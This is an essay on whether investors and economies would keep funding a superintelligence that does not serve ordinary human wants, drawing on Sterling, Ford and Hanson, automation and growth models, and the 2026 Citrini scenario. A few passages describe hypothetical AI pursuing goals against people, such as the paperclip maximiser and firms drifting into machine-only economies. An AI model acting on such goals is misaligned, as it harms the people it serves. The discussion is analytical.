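# Would people keep paying for a superintelligence that does not serve their basic wants?

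## The claim and the assumptions it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Building one takes chips, electricity and engineers, probably for years before the system returns anything, and whoever pays for them could spend the money on something else. Some people conclude that nobody will build a superintelligence, or at least not one that ignores what people ordinarily want. They argue that an economy exists to satisfy human wants, that most of these are base desires such as food, comfort, safety, sex, company, entertainment and status, and that a machine that does nothing to satisfy them would have no customers.

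The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling makes the claim most bluntly, in a short statement on Edge (2013), a website for essays by scientists and writers. He wrote that the "singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours and the future stops being predictable, "has no business model", and that "no major power group in our society is interested in provoking one". Google had just hired Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known promoter, but Sterling argued that the company was "a firmly commercial enterprise" and would not finance the end of the human era.

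Sterling's statement makes two claims that don't depend on its points about engineering (that hardware was not racing out of control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s). The first, "no business model", means no paying customers. The second, "no major power group", means that no state, army or rich patron would step in where customers were missing. Sterling needed both claims, because either kind of payer could be enough on its own.

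Sterling had held the view for some time. In *The Singularity* (2004), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, he treated the singularity as a leftover of the dot-com bubble. The phrase about the business model already appears in Stewart Brand's (2004) summary of the talk. Sterling mocked believers who thought a smooth curve on a graph meant they didn't need to raise funds or win over voters. He also suggested that a society might stop a runaway technology by commercialising the science until the scientists were mercenaries, or that governments might hunt down the technologists after a disaster had levelled a few cities.

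Other science-fiction writers reached similar conclusions. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam attributed the slow progress towards strong AI to a lack of incentives. In an essay quoted in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011), Charles Stross expected "increasingly solicitous machines" that respond to our needs, and no intelligence explosion.

Sterling's account of intentions is now out of date. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that the company is "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring personal superintelligence to everybody. Both companies now spend on a scale that matches these ambitions. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg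 (2026), *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

A defender of Sterling could reply that these companies describe something much tamer than what he said nobody would fund. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said in July 2026 that we are already "in the singularity", but in his version people still love their families and swim in lakes. Perhaps the companies are using the same word for a different product. Whether that rescues the claim depends on exactly what the claim is.

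### The argument in steps

Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

1. **A superintelligence needs vast resources for years before its payoff**, the point at which it returns more to its funders than it costs them. The chief resource is compute, meaning chips and running time. The finances of AI companies show who has covered the cost so far. Experiments in which AI systems try to raise or earn money matter here too, since a system that could pay its own way would need no patron.
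2. **Resources follow human wants.** This is a thesis about economies in general, so economic models are the natural test: of whether machines could replace human buyers, of how much people would pay in advance, and of whether investment stops when workers can no longer buy, as the writer Martin Ford argues. Past projects that ran for decades give a rougher test.
3. **This system does not serve those wants.** The evidence is what AI companies sell, and what their revenue pulls them to build.
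4. **Therefore people starve it of resources, or turn it into something that does serve them.** Cancelled projects, opinion surveys and local fights over data centres show how readily people withhold support. The companies' products show how far the need for revenue changes what they build.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Funders must also be able to tell, while they are still paying, that the system will not serve them, and they must act before it can support itself. A superintelligence needs only a slice of the economy, so the second premise has to hold with very few exceptions. If 95% of spending goes to what people want and the rest can go anywhere, the remaining 5% might be enough to sustain a superintelligence.

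### From a pair of shoes to a data centre

Consumer demand is household spending on goods and services for the household's own use. Derived demand is demand for an input that exists because someone wants what the input helps to make. When someone buys running shoes after seeing them on Instagram, that is consumer demand. The shoe company buys advertisements from Meta because they sell shoes, so that purchase is derived demand. So are Meta's purchases of servers and electricity to run Instagram, and the server maker's purchases of chips. If people stopped buying things, all of these orders would shrink. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) reports that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, and that this revenue funds its compute.

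If Meta uses some of the profit to train a new model, that investment depends much less directly on the shoe buyer, because nobody needs the new model to sell this year's shoes. Meta pays because its managers expect a return later, and expectations can stay wrong for years. An investor can even profit from something that never serves anyone, by selling the stake in time. Sterling made this point in 2023, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Cyberpunk legend Bruce Sterling tackles the rise of artificial intelligence* (2023). He called the AI boom a tech mania and observed that even a far-fetched mania can pay off if its boosters "cash out early enough". This is in some tension with his 2013 statement, since something with no business model can still attract money for a while. It is unclear whether that would be long enough for a superintelligence.

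The belief that consumers ultimately control all spending is old. Adam Smith called consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production". But he was describing what production is for rather than how it worked in practice, and in the same passage he complained that the trade policy of his day almost constantly sacrificed the consumer to the producer. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, trace the idea from Smith to the modern doctrine of consumer sovereignty, which holds that buyers determine what firms make. They think the doctrine is false, and two of their reasons bear directly on the second premise.

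One assumption is about who the consumers are. In 1936, the economist William Hutt, whom most accounts credit with the term "consumer sovereignty", compared purchases to votes. But in a market the richest people have millions or billions of votes, and Hutt wanted progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to reduce this inequality. Without those taxes, "human wants" include the wants of a few billionaires who would like a superintelligence to exist for its own sake, and those wants count in proportion to the billionaires' money.

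Their other reason comes from John Kenneth Galbraith, who argued that firms use advertising and salesmanship to create the wants they then satisfy. He exempted hunger, which needs no advertising, so his criticism does not apply to the most basic wants. But a company that hopes to fund a superintelligence could shape people's other wants.

### What "does not serve base desires" can mean

The third premise is ambiguous, and much of the claim's appeal depends on leaving it so. Three quite different systems fit the description.

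**It serves other human aims**, such as curiosity, power, national security or prestige. Military spending is a comparable case. Fellner and Spash put it at about a fifth of the US federal budget for 2013, and they credit the arms industry and its government backers with satellites, jet aircraft, nuclear power and the internet, none of which households ordered. An AI system that only planned military campaigns and broke codes would have no household customers either, but it would probably find a sponsor quickly.

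One could fairly object that voters pay for armies because they want to be safe, which is a base desire, and that prestige is similarly close to status. But this doesn't help the claim, because if every aim is ultimately a base desire, hardly any real project fails to serve one, and the third premise is almost never true.

**It serves nobody's aims.** The standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft chapter on Stellenbosch University's website, retells it in a footnote. The makers of a superintelligence tell it to maximise paperclips, and it uses all the matter in the universe to do so. No investor would pay for that outcome, not even the paperclip manufacturer. The claim is strong in this case, provided the investors can foresee the outcome.

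People may not keep paying for such a superintelligence, because a system can gradually come to serve nobody. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change is good for profits. Eventually only some customers, and perhaps a few shareholders who want yachts, connect the company to human purposes, and then an algorithm takes over the ownership too. Nobody decides at any stage to fund a machine without a purpose. If enough companies went the same way, the result would be a machine economy, in which AI-run firms trade with one another and sell little or nothing to people.

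**It serves base desires for now, as a means.** OpenAI's account of itself comes close to this. Altman describes hundreds of millions of people who rely on ChatGPT every day, and a "flywheel" in which the economic value they create pays for more infrastructure, which runs more powerful systems. The users want help with an essay or a rash, and their subscriptions help to pay for superintelligence research whether or not they care about it. The claim has very little force here, because consumer demand provides the funding. It could be stronger only if the system had to keep pleasing its customers indefinitely, but calling the service a means implies that at some stage it can stop.

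So the argument works best against a machine that nobody wants, and no large company is asking for money to build one of those.

### Blocking and redirection

The argument concludes that a superintelligence that does not serve people's basic wants would be either blocked or redirected, which are different predictions. Blocking means that investors, buyers, voters or governments withhold what the system needs, so nobody builds it or its operators have to shut it down. Under redirection, the system is built, but the need for revenue or approval turns it towards what people already want. Sterling's 2004 talk included a version of blocking in the police hunt and a version of redirection in the commercialised scientists. If superintelligences exist in 2040 and are used to plan holidays, the redirection prediction will have been correct and the blocking prediction wrong.

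Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by Zuckerberg, reads like a plan for redirection. In a letter a year earlier, he had called it an open question what superintelligence would be directed towards. His own AI agent now monitors his sleep, watches him train and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Meta plans to give billions of people free versions. Those who want more compute will bid for it in an auction, which Zuckerberg says will steer capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people can pay, so Hutt's difficulty about unequal votes applies again.

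It is less clear that people want to be served in this way, and a company that tries to satisfy base desires can misjudge them. In *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studies how people relate to technology, about the plan. Turkle answered that most parents want more time with their children, not an AI that takes over that time.

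A deeper problem with treating Meta as a case of redirection is that customers see only the product. Lichtenberg reports that Zuckerberg wants most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. That leaves some for other uses, and in the same weeks Wang wrote that the models would clearly become able to automate all of AI research. A firm can use part of its compute to sell baking advice and another part to pursue something else. For redirection to do what the claim says, it has to affect the underlying system as well as the product.

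### Whether the case for human-level AI carries over

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* gives a philosophical argument about the third premise. It is a chapter in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, a collection on AI ethics edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann (2026). The chapter accepts that there are decent reasons to build AI that matches human performance at most tasks, since it could take over dangerous work and drudgery and replace workers cheaply. But it argues that these reasons mostly do not support building superintelligence.

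The argument starts from the observation that intelligence is not one quantity. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different capacities, each good enough for the animal's way of life, and an extra capacity can be a burden if it uses energy or brings in more information than the animal can process. So a more intelligent system is not necessarily more useful to us. According to the chapter, a system with every cognitive capacity at its maximum might solve any soluble problem, but nobody knows how to build it, and it could need so much computing and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited system, better than people at selected things, is more likely to arrive in time but may lack the capacity the problem requires. Poverty and climate change are also hard largely because many self-interested parties have to act together, and a clever plan does not make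 them do so. The chapter adds, following Daniel Dennett, that a machine able to solve problems we cannot would need the freedom to set its own goals, and might set goals that are bad for us.

Some of the chapter's argument is dated. It finds no reason for confidence that superintelligence is possible, and relies partly on the shortcomings of the AI systems of its day. Lichtenberg reports that when Wang wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, he was reacting to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, of a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis made with the company's Claude model. The point about coordination holds up better because it does not depend on how good the models are.

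Even an updated version of the chapter, though, would leave a gap in its support for the claim about funding. The chapter considers whether humanity has good reason to take large risks for a superintelligence, but an investor needs only to expect the next model to earn more than it costs, which can be true even if humanity has no such reason. The chapter also allows that human-level AI could replace workers cost-effectively, which gives investors a motive to fund it. Only the progress from human level to superintelligence then lacks an obvious source of funding, and it may not need a separate one. Altman's essay describes faster AI research as perhaps the most significant use of advanced AI. If he is right, a company that has paid for human-level systems already owns the systems that would do the research for the next ones.

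## Economic models: does investment stop when workers can no longer buy?

The claim's second premise is that resources follow human wants. If that is true, an economy whose workers lose their wages should struggle to pay for anything, including better machines, because most people depend on their wages to buy what they want. An AI good enough to replace them at work would also eliminate the income that indirectly paid for it, and funding might run out before anyone had built a superintelligence.

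How serious this is depends on the labour share and the marginal propensity to consume. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. The marginal propensity to consume is the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption. Workers spend most of an extra dollar and rich owners spend little of it, so household spending falls when income moves from workers to owners, unless something else makes up for it. Much of the disagreement is about what could do so.

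### Ford and Hanson

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford made the argument in a 2009 book, *The Lights in the Tunnel*, and defended it that year against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In 1998 Hanson had written a paper on what happens to growth when machines can fully replace human workers. His models suggested that growth could speed up by a factor of ten or more, while wages might fall below what a person needs to live on. Ford thought these could not both happen. Ford, in *Response to Robin Hanson*, argued roughly as follows:

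1. Machines take over most routine jobs, and wages collapse for the majority of workers.
2. Wages pay for most consumption, because workers are also consumers and support other consumers. So consumption falls too, and it falls further because people who still have jobs expect to lose them.
3. Businesses invest only to profit from future consumption. Ford, writing as a business owner, could think of no other good reason.
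4. With little future consumption to look forward to, businesses stop investing. Investment therefore can't fill the gap that consumers leave.

He thinks cheaper goods would not rescue the consumers, because many low-paid workers would struggle to pay for housing and health care even if shopping at Wal-Mart were free.

Ford was writing about machines that do routine work, and he expected theoretical physicists to keep their jobs. This makes his argument stronger when applied to superintelligence, because demand would collapse while machines were still mediocre, which would remove the incentive to build more capable ones.

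Hanson had suggested that people could live on what they own. If humans kept a constant fraction of the capital, their incomes could rise quickly even as wages fell. Ford replied that an asset is worth what investors expect it to earn, and that investors would expect very little as consumers disappeared. They would have to believe that asset prices will rise, that the gains will let people consume, and that this consumption will justify the prices. "Where would these courageous initial investors come from?" he asked. He recalled a television report from the financial crisis about very rich people having gold shipped to their estates.

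Circularity alone is a weak objection, because an ordinary economy is also circular. Firms hire because they expect customers, and customers have money because firms hire. Ford's argument also requires that nobody would invest first. That is plausible if investors wait until consumers are already poor, but much less so if they invest while most people still have wages.

In a dismissive reply to the book, Hanson argued that if labour's share of income falls, capital's share must rise, so the income still exists and somebody can spend it. He called Ford's theory of mass-market production "nothing like standard economic theory", because "producers can focus on giving the rich what they want". In his view, inequality might be unjust or politically dangerous, but it would not make the economy collapse.

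Ford answered with a scenario in which unemployment passes 15% and then 20% after a breakthrough in machine learning. Homeowners who expect to lose their jobs hoard their money and stop paying their mortgages, and renters stop paying their rent. He wrote that the problem is how much will be produced, not how production is divided. Hanson conceded that a sudden change would be disruptive but denied that disruption implies falling production. Ford then posted a graph of the recession under way at the time, in which US output had dropped well below its potential.

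Ford was right that shares of income don't measure total income. If capital receives 95% of a much smaller output, its owners may be no richer than before. But his graph came from a financial crisis, and a slump of a few years is very different from permanent decline. Hanson assumed an economy where people and machines are put to use, and the question is who gets the income. Ford assumed one where firms produce only what they expect to sell, so machines can stand idle.

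### Why each firm keeps buying AI

Ford's argument also treats businesses as though they reacted together. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that each decide for themselves. Even with perfect foresight about how layoffs reduce their customers' spending, the firms keep replacing workers.

In the model, *N* identical firms sell to the same market. Each has a fixed number of tasks. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves

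*s* = *w* − *c*.

Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the firms' goods. A worker who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the lost wage through a new job, benefits or some other source. So each automated task removes from the market

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

The firms share the market equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/*N* of this revenue and its rivals lose the rest. Tasks also become steadily harder to automate, at a rate *k*. A firm keeps going until the saving on the next task no longer covers its own lost revenue and the cost of integration. The fraction of tasks it automates is therefore

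(*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

If all the firms could decide together, with no aim but the highest total profit, they would count the whole of the lost revenue and automate only

(*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Both fractions must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose, for example, that AI costs 30% of a wage (*c*/*w* = 0.30), workers spend half their income on these goods (λ = 0.5), displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay (η = 0.30), and *k* = *w*. Then *s* = 0.70*w* and ℓ = 0.5 × 0.70 × *w* = 0.35*w*. If the firms decided jointly, they would automate 0.70 − 0.35 = 35% of tasks. Five competing firms automate 0.70 − 0.35/5 = 63%, and as the number of firms grows, the share approaches 70%, twice the joint optimum.

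The same equations give the money flows, which this table shows as percentages of the wage bill before automation. Workers' income includes any income that displaced workers recover.

| | Firms decide jointly | Five competing firms | Very many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 35% | 63% | 70% |
| Spending on AI | 10.5% | 18.9% | 21% |
| Workers' income | 75.5% | 55.9% | 51% |
| Gain in firms' profit | 6.1% | 2.2% | 0% |

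In the last column, the firms have cut their workers' income almost in half and gained nothing, but they are paying AI suppliers twice as much as they would if they could cooperate. No firm can do better by stopping, because it would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs and lose its own savings. With five firms, worry about lost customers would stop a firm from automating only if AI cost at least 93% of a wage.

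This is a serious difficulty for the claim that people would starve AI of money. The sellers of AI still get paid, even though everyone involved can see that demand is falling. More capable AI makes the problem worse. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI produces more per task than a worker, each firm automates even more in the hope of taking customers from the others, and the gains cancel out. Ford wanted to give most people a supplementary income, which in this model would keep up living standards without changing how much any firm automates. A tax on each automated task could change that. For five firms, the right tax would be 28% of a wage per task. This would be a partial form of blocking, since the firms would still automate 35% of their tasks.

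The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' goods, which is roughly the opposite of what Hanson expected. In an extension where they spend a fraction *h* of their profits in the sector, each firm behaves as if it had *N*(1 − *h*) + *h* competitors, itself included, instead of *N*. When owners spend half their profits, five firms act like three, and automation falls only from 63% to about 58%. With very many firms, automation hardly changes. In a simpler version without integration costs, owners' spending makes up for all the lost demand once *h* reaches ℓ/*s*, which is one half in the example. But if the demand lost per task (ℓ) is larger than the saving (*s*), even all their profits could not make up for it. So spending by the rich can raise total demand a lot, as Hanson thought, without giving firms much reason to buy less AI.

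The model shows that a fall in consumer demand need not reduce AI suppliers' revenue, at least for a while, and that those suppliers can use the revenue for something else. But the model is limited to a single period, in which firms choose how much of an existing AI to use and nobody has to finance the next one. It also leaves out what happens to the money firms pay for AI, so we can't tell whether suppliers spend it on salaries, dividends or more chips. And the AI in the model makes things for consumers, so it still earns money by serving human wants indirectly, as Meta's servers do.

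### What the owners do with their money

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas tests whether Ford's argument could work at all. Imas begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 of each per day and no more. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, and total demand is 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of their capacity sits idle and the owners have no reason to build more.

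His model turns this into an equation. Firms produce whatever people want to buy, and households buy a baseline amount plus a fraction of their income. Output is then

*Y* = baseline consumption / (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the marginal propensity to consume averaged over workers' and owners' income. Imas supposes that workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents. With a labour share of 0.60, *m* is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62. Baseline consumption of 38 gives an output of 38/0.38 = 100.

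Then advanced AI arrives, and the labour share drops to 0.05. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to about 40. Now *m* is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235, and output is 40/0.765, or about 52. Output has fallen by nearly half, even though the economy can produce more than before.

Imas doubts that this will happen, partly because the labour share would have to fall so far. He expects people to keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence, trust or a human's legal judgement. On his own numbers, though, the labour share wouldn't have to fall far. If baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40, output drops below 100 once the labour share is under about 57%. If baseline consumption doubles to about 76, output stays near 100 even with a labour share of 5%. The result depends much more on how quickly people run out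 of things to want than on the labour share.

His other doubts are also strongest there. People have kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, and AI could add companions, virtual worlds and longer lives. New products would give firms a reason to invest. He also thinks governments would step in before output fell, with more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public fund that pays everyone a dividend. He concludes that weak demand could make AI-driven growth disappointing but probably not negative.

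Imas points out another weakness in his equation. Owners save most of their income, but the basic version leaves out the investment those savings would normally finance. He therefore adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. Baseline consumption then has to be 23 for output to begin at 100. After the labour share collapses, households buy 23 plus 23.5% of income, so keeping output at 100 would require investment of 53.5, more than half of output. Imas considers that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. If investment stays at 15% of output, the economy settles at 23/0.615, or about 37.

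This scenario would be bleak for most people, but it would favour someone who wants to build a superintelligence. The owners have enormous savings and have run out of things to buy. Interest rates have fallen as low as they can go, and labour and machines are idle. Such an economy lacks huge projects with distant payoffs. Ford would answer that a project like this could never pay off without consumers. That is true if every investment has to end in a sale to a household, but not if machines can be the buyers or an owner simply wants the thing built. On Imas's island, an owner who wanted an enormous monument could have one almost for free. When base desires are easier to satisfy, more resources are left for other purposes.

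Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which the economy shrinks for almost the opposite reason, a shortage of savings. People work when young, some of them writing code, and live on their savings when old. When better technology makes code last longer, programmers do well at first because their work keeps its value, but old code piles up and competes with new programmers. For example, once a chess program beats every human, nobody needs to pay for a better one. Programmers then move to jobs that only people can do and push down wages there. The young earn less and so save less, which leaves less money for the economy's machines and buildings.

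In one simulation with a low saving rate, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. The stock of physical capital shrinks by 65%, and wages fall by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. This explains how resources could dry up better than Ford's account does, because the funds for investment disappear even if people still want to invest. But each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which leaves plenty of time for governments and pension funds to react, and for someone to finish a superintelligence during the boom.

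### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), by CitriniResearch with the investor Alap Shah, briefly alarmed Wall Street with a version of these ideas. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, which CitriniResearch and Shah call a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, US unemployment is 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak, and labour's share of GDP has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Companies have replaced office workers with AI and used the savings to buy more AI. The economy produces "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households.

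The memo's answer to Ford is that AI spending continues through the slump because companies fund it with what they save on wages. In a hypothetical example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by a seventh. As long as its revenue drops by less than $15 million, the company is better off than before, so poor sales give it a reason to buy more AI. CitriniResearch calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

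This argument is convincing for companies that use AI, and it is consistent with the logic of *The AI Layoff Trap*. It is less convincing for companies that build data centres, because they have to spend the money long before they collect any fees. In the memo, they spend $150–200 billion a quarter even as loans default and credit markets seize up. Perhaps their profits would cover it. But if they depend on borrowing, a financial crisis could stop them from building even while customers were still eager to buy.

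Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. Its *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight, points out that measured output always equals measured spending. If AI raises measured output, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so someone must be paying for the extra output.

This criticism of the phrase "Ghost GDP" is correct, but it is weaker against the rest of the scenario, in which output does eventually fall. The accounting identity also doesn't determine which kind of spending rises. An economy could sell less to households each year and build more data centres, and its accounts would still balance. That possibility matters more to the claim about superintelligence than whether there is a recession, because it would mean that consumer spending no longer determined where resources went.

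Flight also argues that owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers but still spend some, and that governments tax and redistribute some of the rest. He thinks a lasting slump would require AI to spread quickly, replace nearly all labour and face no shortage of computing power, while governments did nothing and investors found almost nothing to invest in. He adds a point the memo leaves out: replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more compute than firms now use, which would raise its price, and firms stop automating a task once that costs more than paying a worker to do it. In the Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model, this corresponds to a shrinking *s*. It would slow the layoffs, but it would also make chips and electricity more valuable, so the companies that own them would be unlikely to run short of money.

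Labour-market figures also supported Flight. In early 2026 unemployment was 4.28%, and job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that some readers of the dispute pointed to "Engels' pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per head grew but wages stagnated. That is an awkward precedent for Citadel's optimism and also for Ford, since the economy grew without workers getting richer. Those workers' wages did not collapse, however, and no industrial economy has gone through the collapse in pay that Ford described.

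### The US economy in late 2026

So far the US economy looks more like Hanson's than Ford's. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reads the upward revision as a sign that the economy had even more momentum than earlier estimates suggested. Private demand grew faster than output. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports growth of 5.8% in final sales to private domestic purchasers, which is household spending plus private fixed investment. The forecast he cites for the following quarter is lower, at 2.9%.

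Lichtenberg quotes Bank of America Institute analysts who wrote in February that labour income was steadily shrinking relative to GDP and that recent productivity gains had gone to profits.

In the simplest version of Imas's model, moving one percentage point of income from workers to owners reduces output by about 1.8%, if nothing else changes. The US labour share fell and output grew, so something else did change. The obvious candidate is investment, which this version leaves out. But the shift has also been slow, with labour's share of GDP falling from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, according to CitriniResearch. That is still far above 5%, and growth from other causes could easily hide the effect of losing eight points over fifty years.

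Growth figures don't measure how far machines have replaced workers. In February Flight pointed to survey data in which daily use of AI at work was fairly stable, and saw little evidence in it that mass displacement was imminent. But in the CitriniResearch memo's scenario, the economy booms in 2026 and the recession does not start until 2027, so the third-quarter figures fit the opening of that scenario about as well as they fit Flight's reply.

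Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more specific sign, falling profits during mass layoffs. Cheaper production normally raises profits, so that combination would be hard to explain without their trap. They would look first in industries with many competitors, such as customer support and software services, but they accept that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to show.

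Growth figures are an even weaker test of Ford's third step, that businesses invest only for the sake of future consumption. Investors in 2026 could still expect most households to have wages. Some may be counting on those households as customers and others may not care, but the accounts record the same orders for chips and buildings either way. We could distinguish the two groups only by seeing what happens to those orders after household spending has been falling for several years.

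## Economic models: can machines take the place of human buyers?

Ford thought that businesses invest only for future human consumption. He would be wrong if machines could be the customers. A mine run by AI needs trucks, the truck factory needs steel, and no person has to place either order. Such a machine economy could keep itself going, according to most models of it. The models explain much less about how it would begin, which matters more here because somebody has to pay for the first machines.

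The blogger Scott Alexander considered both questions in "Ascended Economy?" (2016), the Slate Star Codex essay about the battery company that replaces its people one by one. He gives a reason to think that an economy of such companies should never come about. At the start there are only people, so the first company has to sell to them. The next can sell to people or to the first company, and so on, so every company serves people either directly or through its customers. Ownership also traces back to people, because they fund the first company and so indirectly own a share of any company it later invests in. A rich person could pay for a group of companies that serve only each other, but Alexander asks why anyone would want to.

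This is a better defence of the claim's second premise than Ford's, because it explains why resources should follow human wants. But Alexander thinks it could fail through accident, drift or rich founders.

Companies might fall into a closed loop by accident if their trading rules happened to fit together. In one real case, two pricing programs pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. This shows how easily programs can react to each other in unintended ways, but raising a price uses up no materials. A loop that builds things would need materials that somebody already owns.

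Drift happens in long supply chains. A mining company might have a hundred layers of customers between it and any household, and each layer might want something slightly different from what the next one needs. If, for illustration, each layer passes on 99% of the original purpose, 37% is left after a hundred layers. At 95% per layer, less than 1% is left. Alexander mentions people who considered spending millions on floating platforms halfway between New York and London to trade on the tiny signal delay between the two markets, and he isn't sure whose needs that serves.

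Finally, a rich founder might give a non-human entity some money and an aim. Alexander imagines an AI-run charity for mathematical research that holds 0.1% of the economy's money. He thinks the economy would still overwhelmingly serve people, because such an entity has influence only in proportion to its money. That could change if its money grew faster than the rest of the economy.

### A loop of steel and robots

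Alexander's example of an accidental loop has two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, the other uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. He gives no quantities, so suppose that a robot takes two tonnes of steel to build and produces three tonnes in a year before wearing out. If a robot sells for 2.5 tonnes, the robot maker gains half a tonne on the sale and the mining company gains half a tonne by using it, so both companies profit without any person buying anything.

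If the companies turn all their steel into robots, the number of robots grows by a factor of 3/2 = 1.5 a year. A hundred robots become 150 after one year, 225 after two, and about 5,770 after ten. If people take a fraction *x* of each year's steel output for themselves, the growth factor drops to 1.5(1 − *x*).

| Steel that people take each year | Yearly growth factor | Robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|
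| None | 1.5 | 5,767 |
| 10% of output | 1.35 | 2,011 |
| 20% of output | 1.2 | 619 |
| One third of output | 1.0 | 100 |
| 40% of output | 0.9 | 35 |
| A fixed 60 tonnes | 1.2, rising towards 1.5 | 2,367 |

The last row describes people with limited wants. Their 60 tonnes are 20% of output in the first year but under 1% after ten years, and by then that share barely slows the loop.

A loop that gives people nothing also outgrows its rivals. If it starts with as many robots as one that gives them 20%, it has about 87 times as many after twenty years. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes an economy like this, where the only demand left without people would be firms' demand for investment goods. That demand would serve no purpose and would exist because economic selection favours the firms that grow fastest. The paper leaves open whether firms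 that each maximise their own growth would also maximise the growth of the whole economy.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case in the 1930s, for any number of goods. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains, a set of processes turns some goods into others, and nothing comes in from outside. Suppose process *i* runs at intensity *S*ᵢ, and at unit intensity uses *b*ᵢ of a given good and makes *a*ᵢ of it. The problem is to choose the intensities so that, for every good,

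Σ *S*ᵢ*a*ᵢ ≥ ρ Σ *S*ᵢ*b*ᵢ,

with the growth factor ρ as large as possible. If the largest possible ρ is above one, the economy can expand on its own output, and if it is below one the economy shrinks. For the steel loop, counting a year's mining and the building of new robots as one process, ρ is 1.5.

This condition does not include customers. Von Neumann counted workers' necessities among the inputs to production, so people appear in his model much as fuel does, and an economy that no longer needs workers can drop those necessities. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, the maximum growth rate should rise with the number of available technologies and fall when the economy has to produce more kinds of goods. Dropping workers' necessities should therefore help the economy grow, because it would no longer have to produce bread, houses and haircuts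 as well as steel.

Economists later proved "turnpike theorems" about this model, which weaken Alexander's argument. They show that the best path for an economy that cares about long-run welfare mostly coincides with the path of fastest growth, much as a driver on a long journey takes the motorway even if it doesn't lead straight to the destination. In the steel example, owners who keep the stock at 100 robots can take 100 tonnes a year for ever. If they take nothing for ten years, they can then take about 5,770 tonnes a year for ever. So a patient investor with ordinary wants has a reason to pay for something that looks like a closed loop for a decade. It would become a real closed loop if the investor kept putting off taking any steel, or lost control of the robots before doing so.

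### How fast people's share of the wealth shrinks

Alexander's other safeguard was that people own the shares. The ownership share is the fraction of productive wealth that people own, directly or through funds and governments. Once wages are gone, it largely determines how much people can buy and what they can refuse to finance.

Suppose people earn interest at a rate *r* on their wealth and consume a fraction *c* of it each year. Their wealth then grows at *r* − *c*. If all productive wealth grows at *g*, the ownership share *s* grows at

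*r* − *c* − *g*.

When the interest rate equals the growth rate, *r* and *g* cancel, and the share shrinks at exactly the rate at which people consume out of their wealth:

*s*(*t*) = *s*(0)e^(−*ct*).

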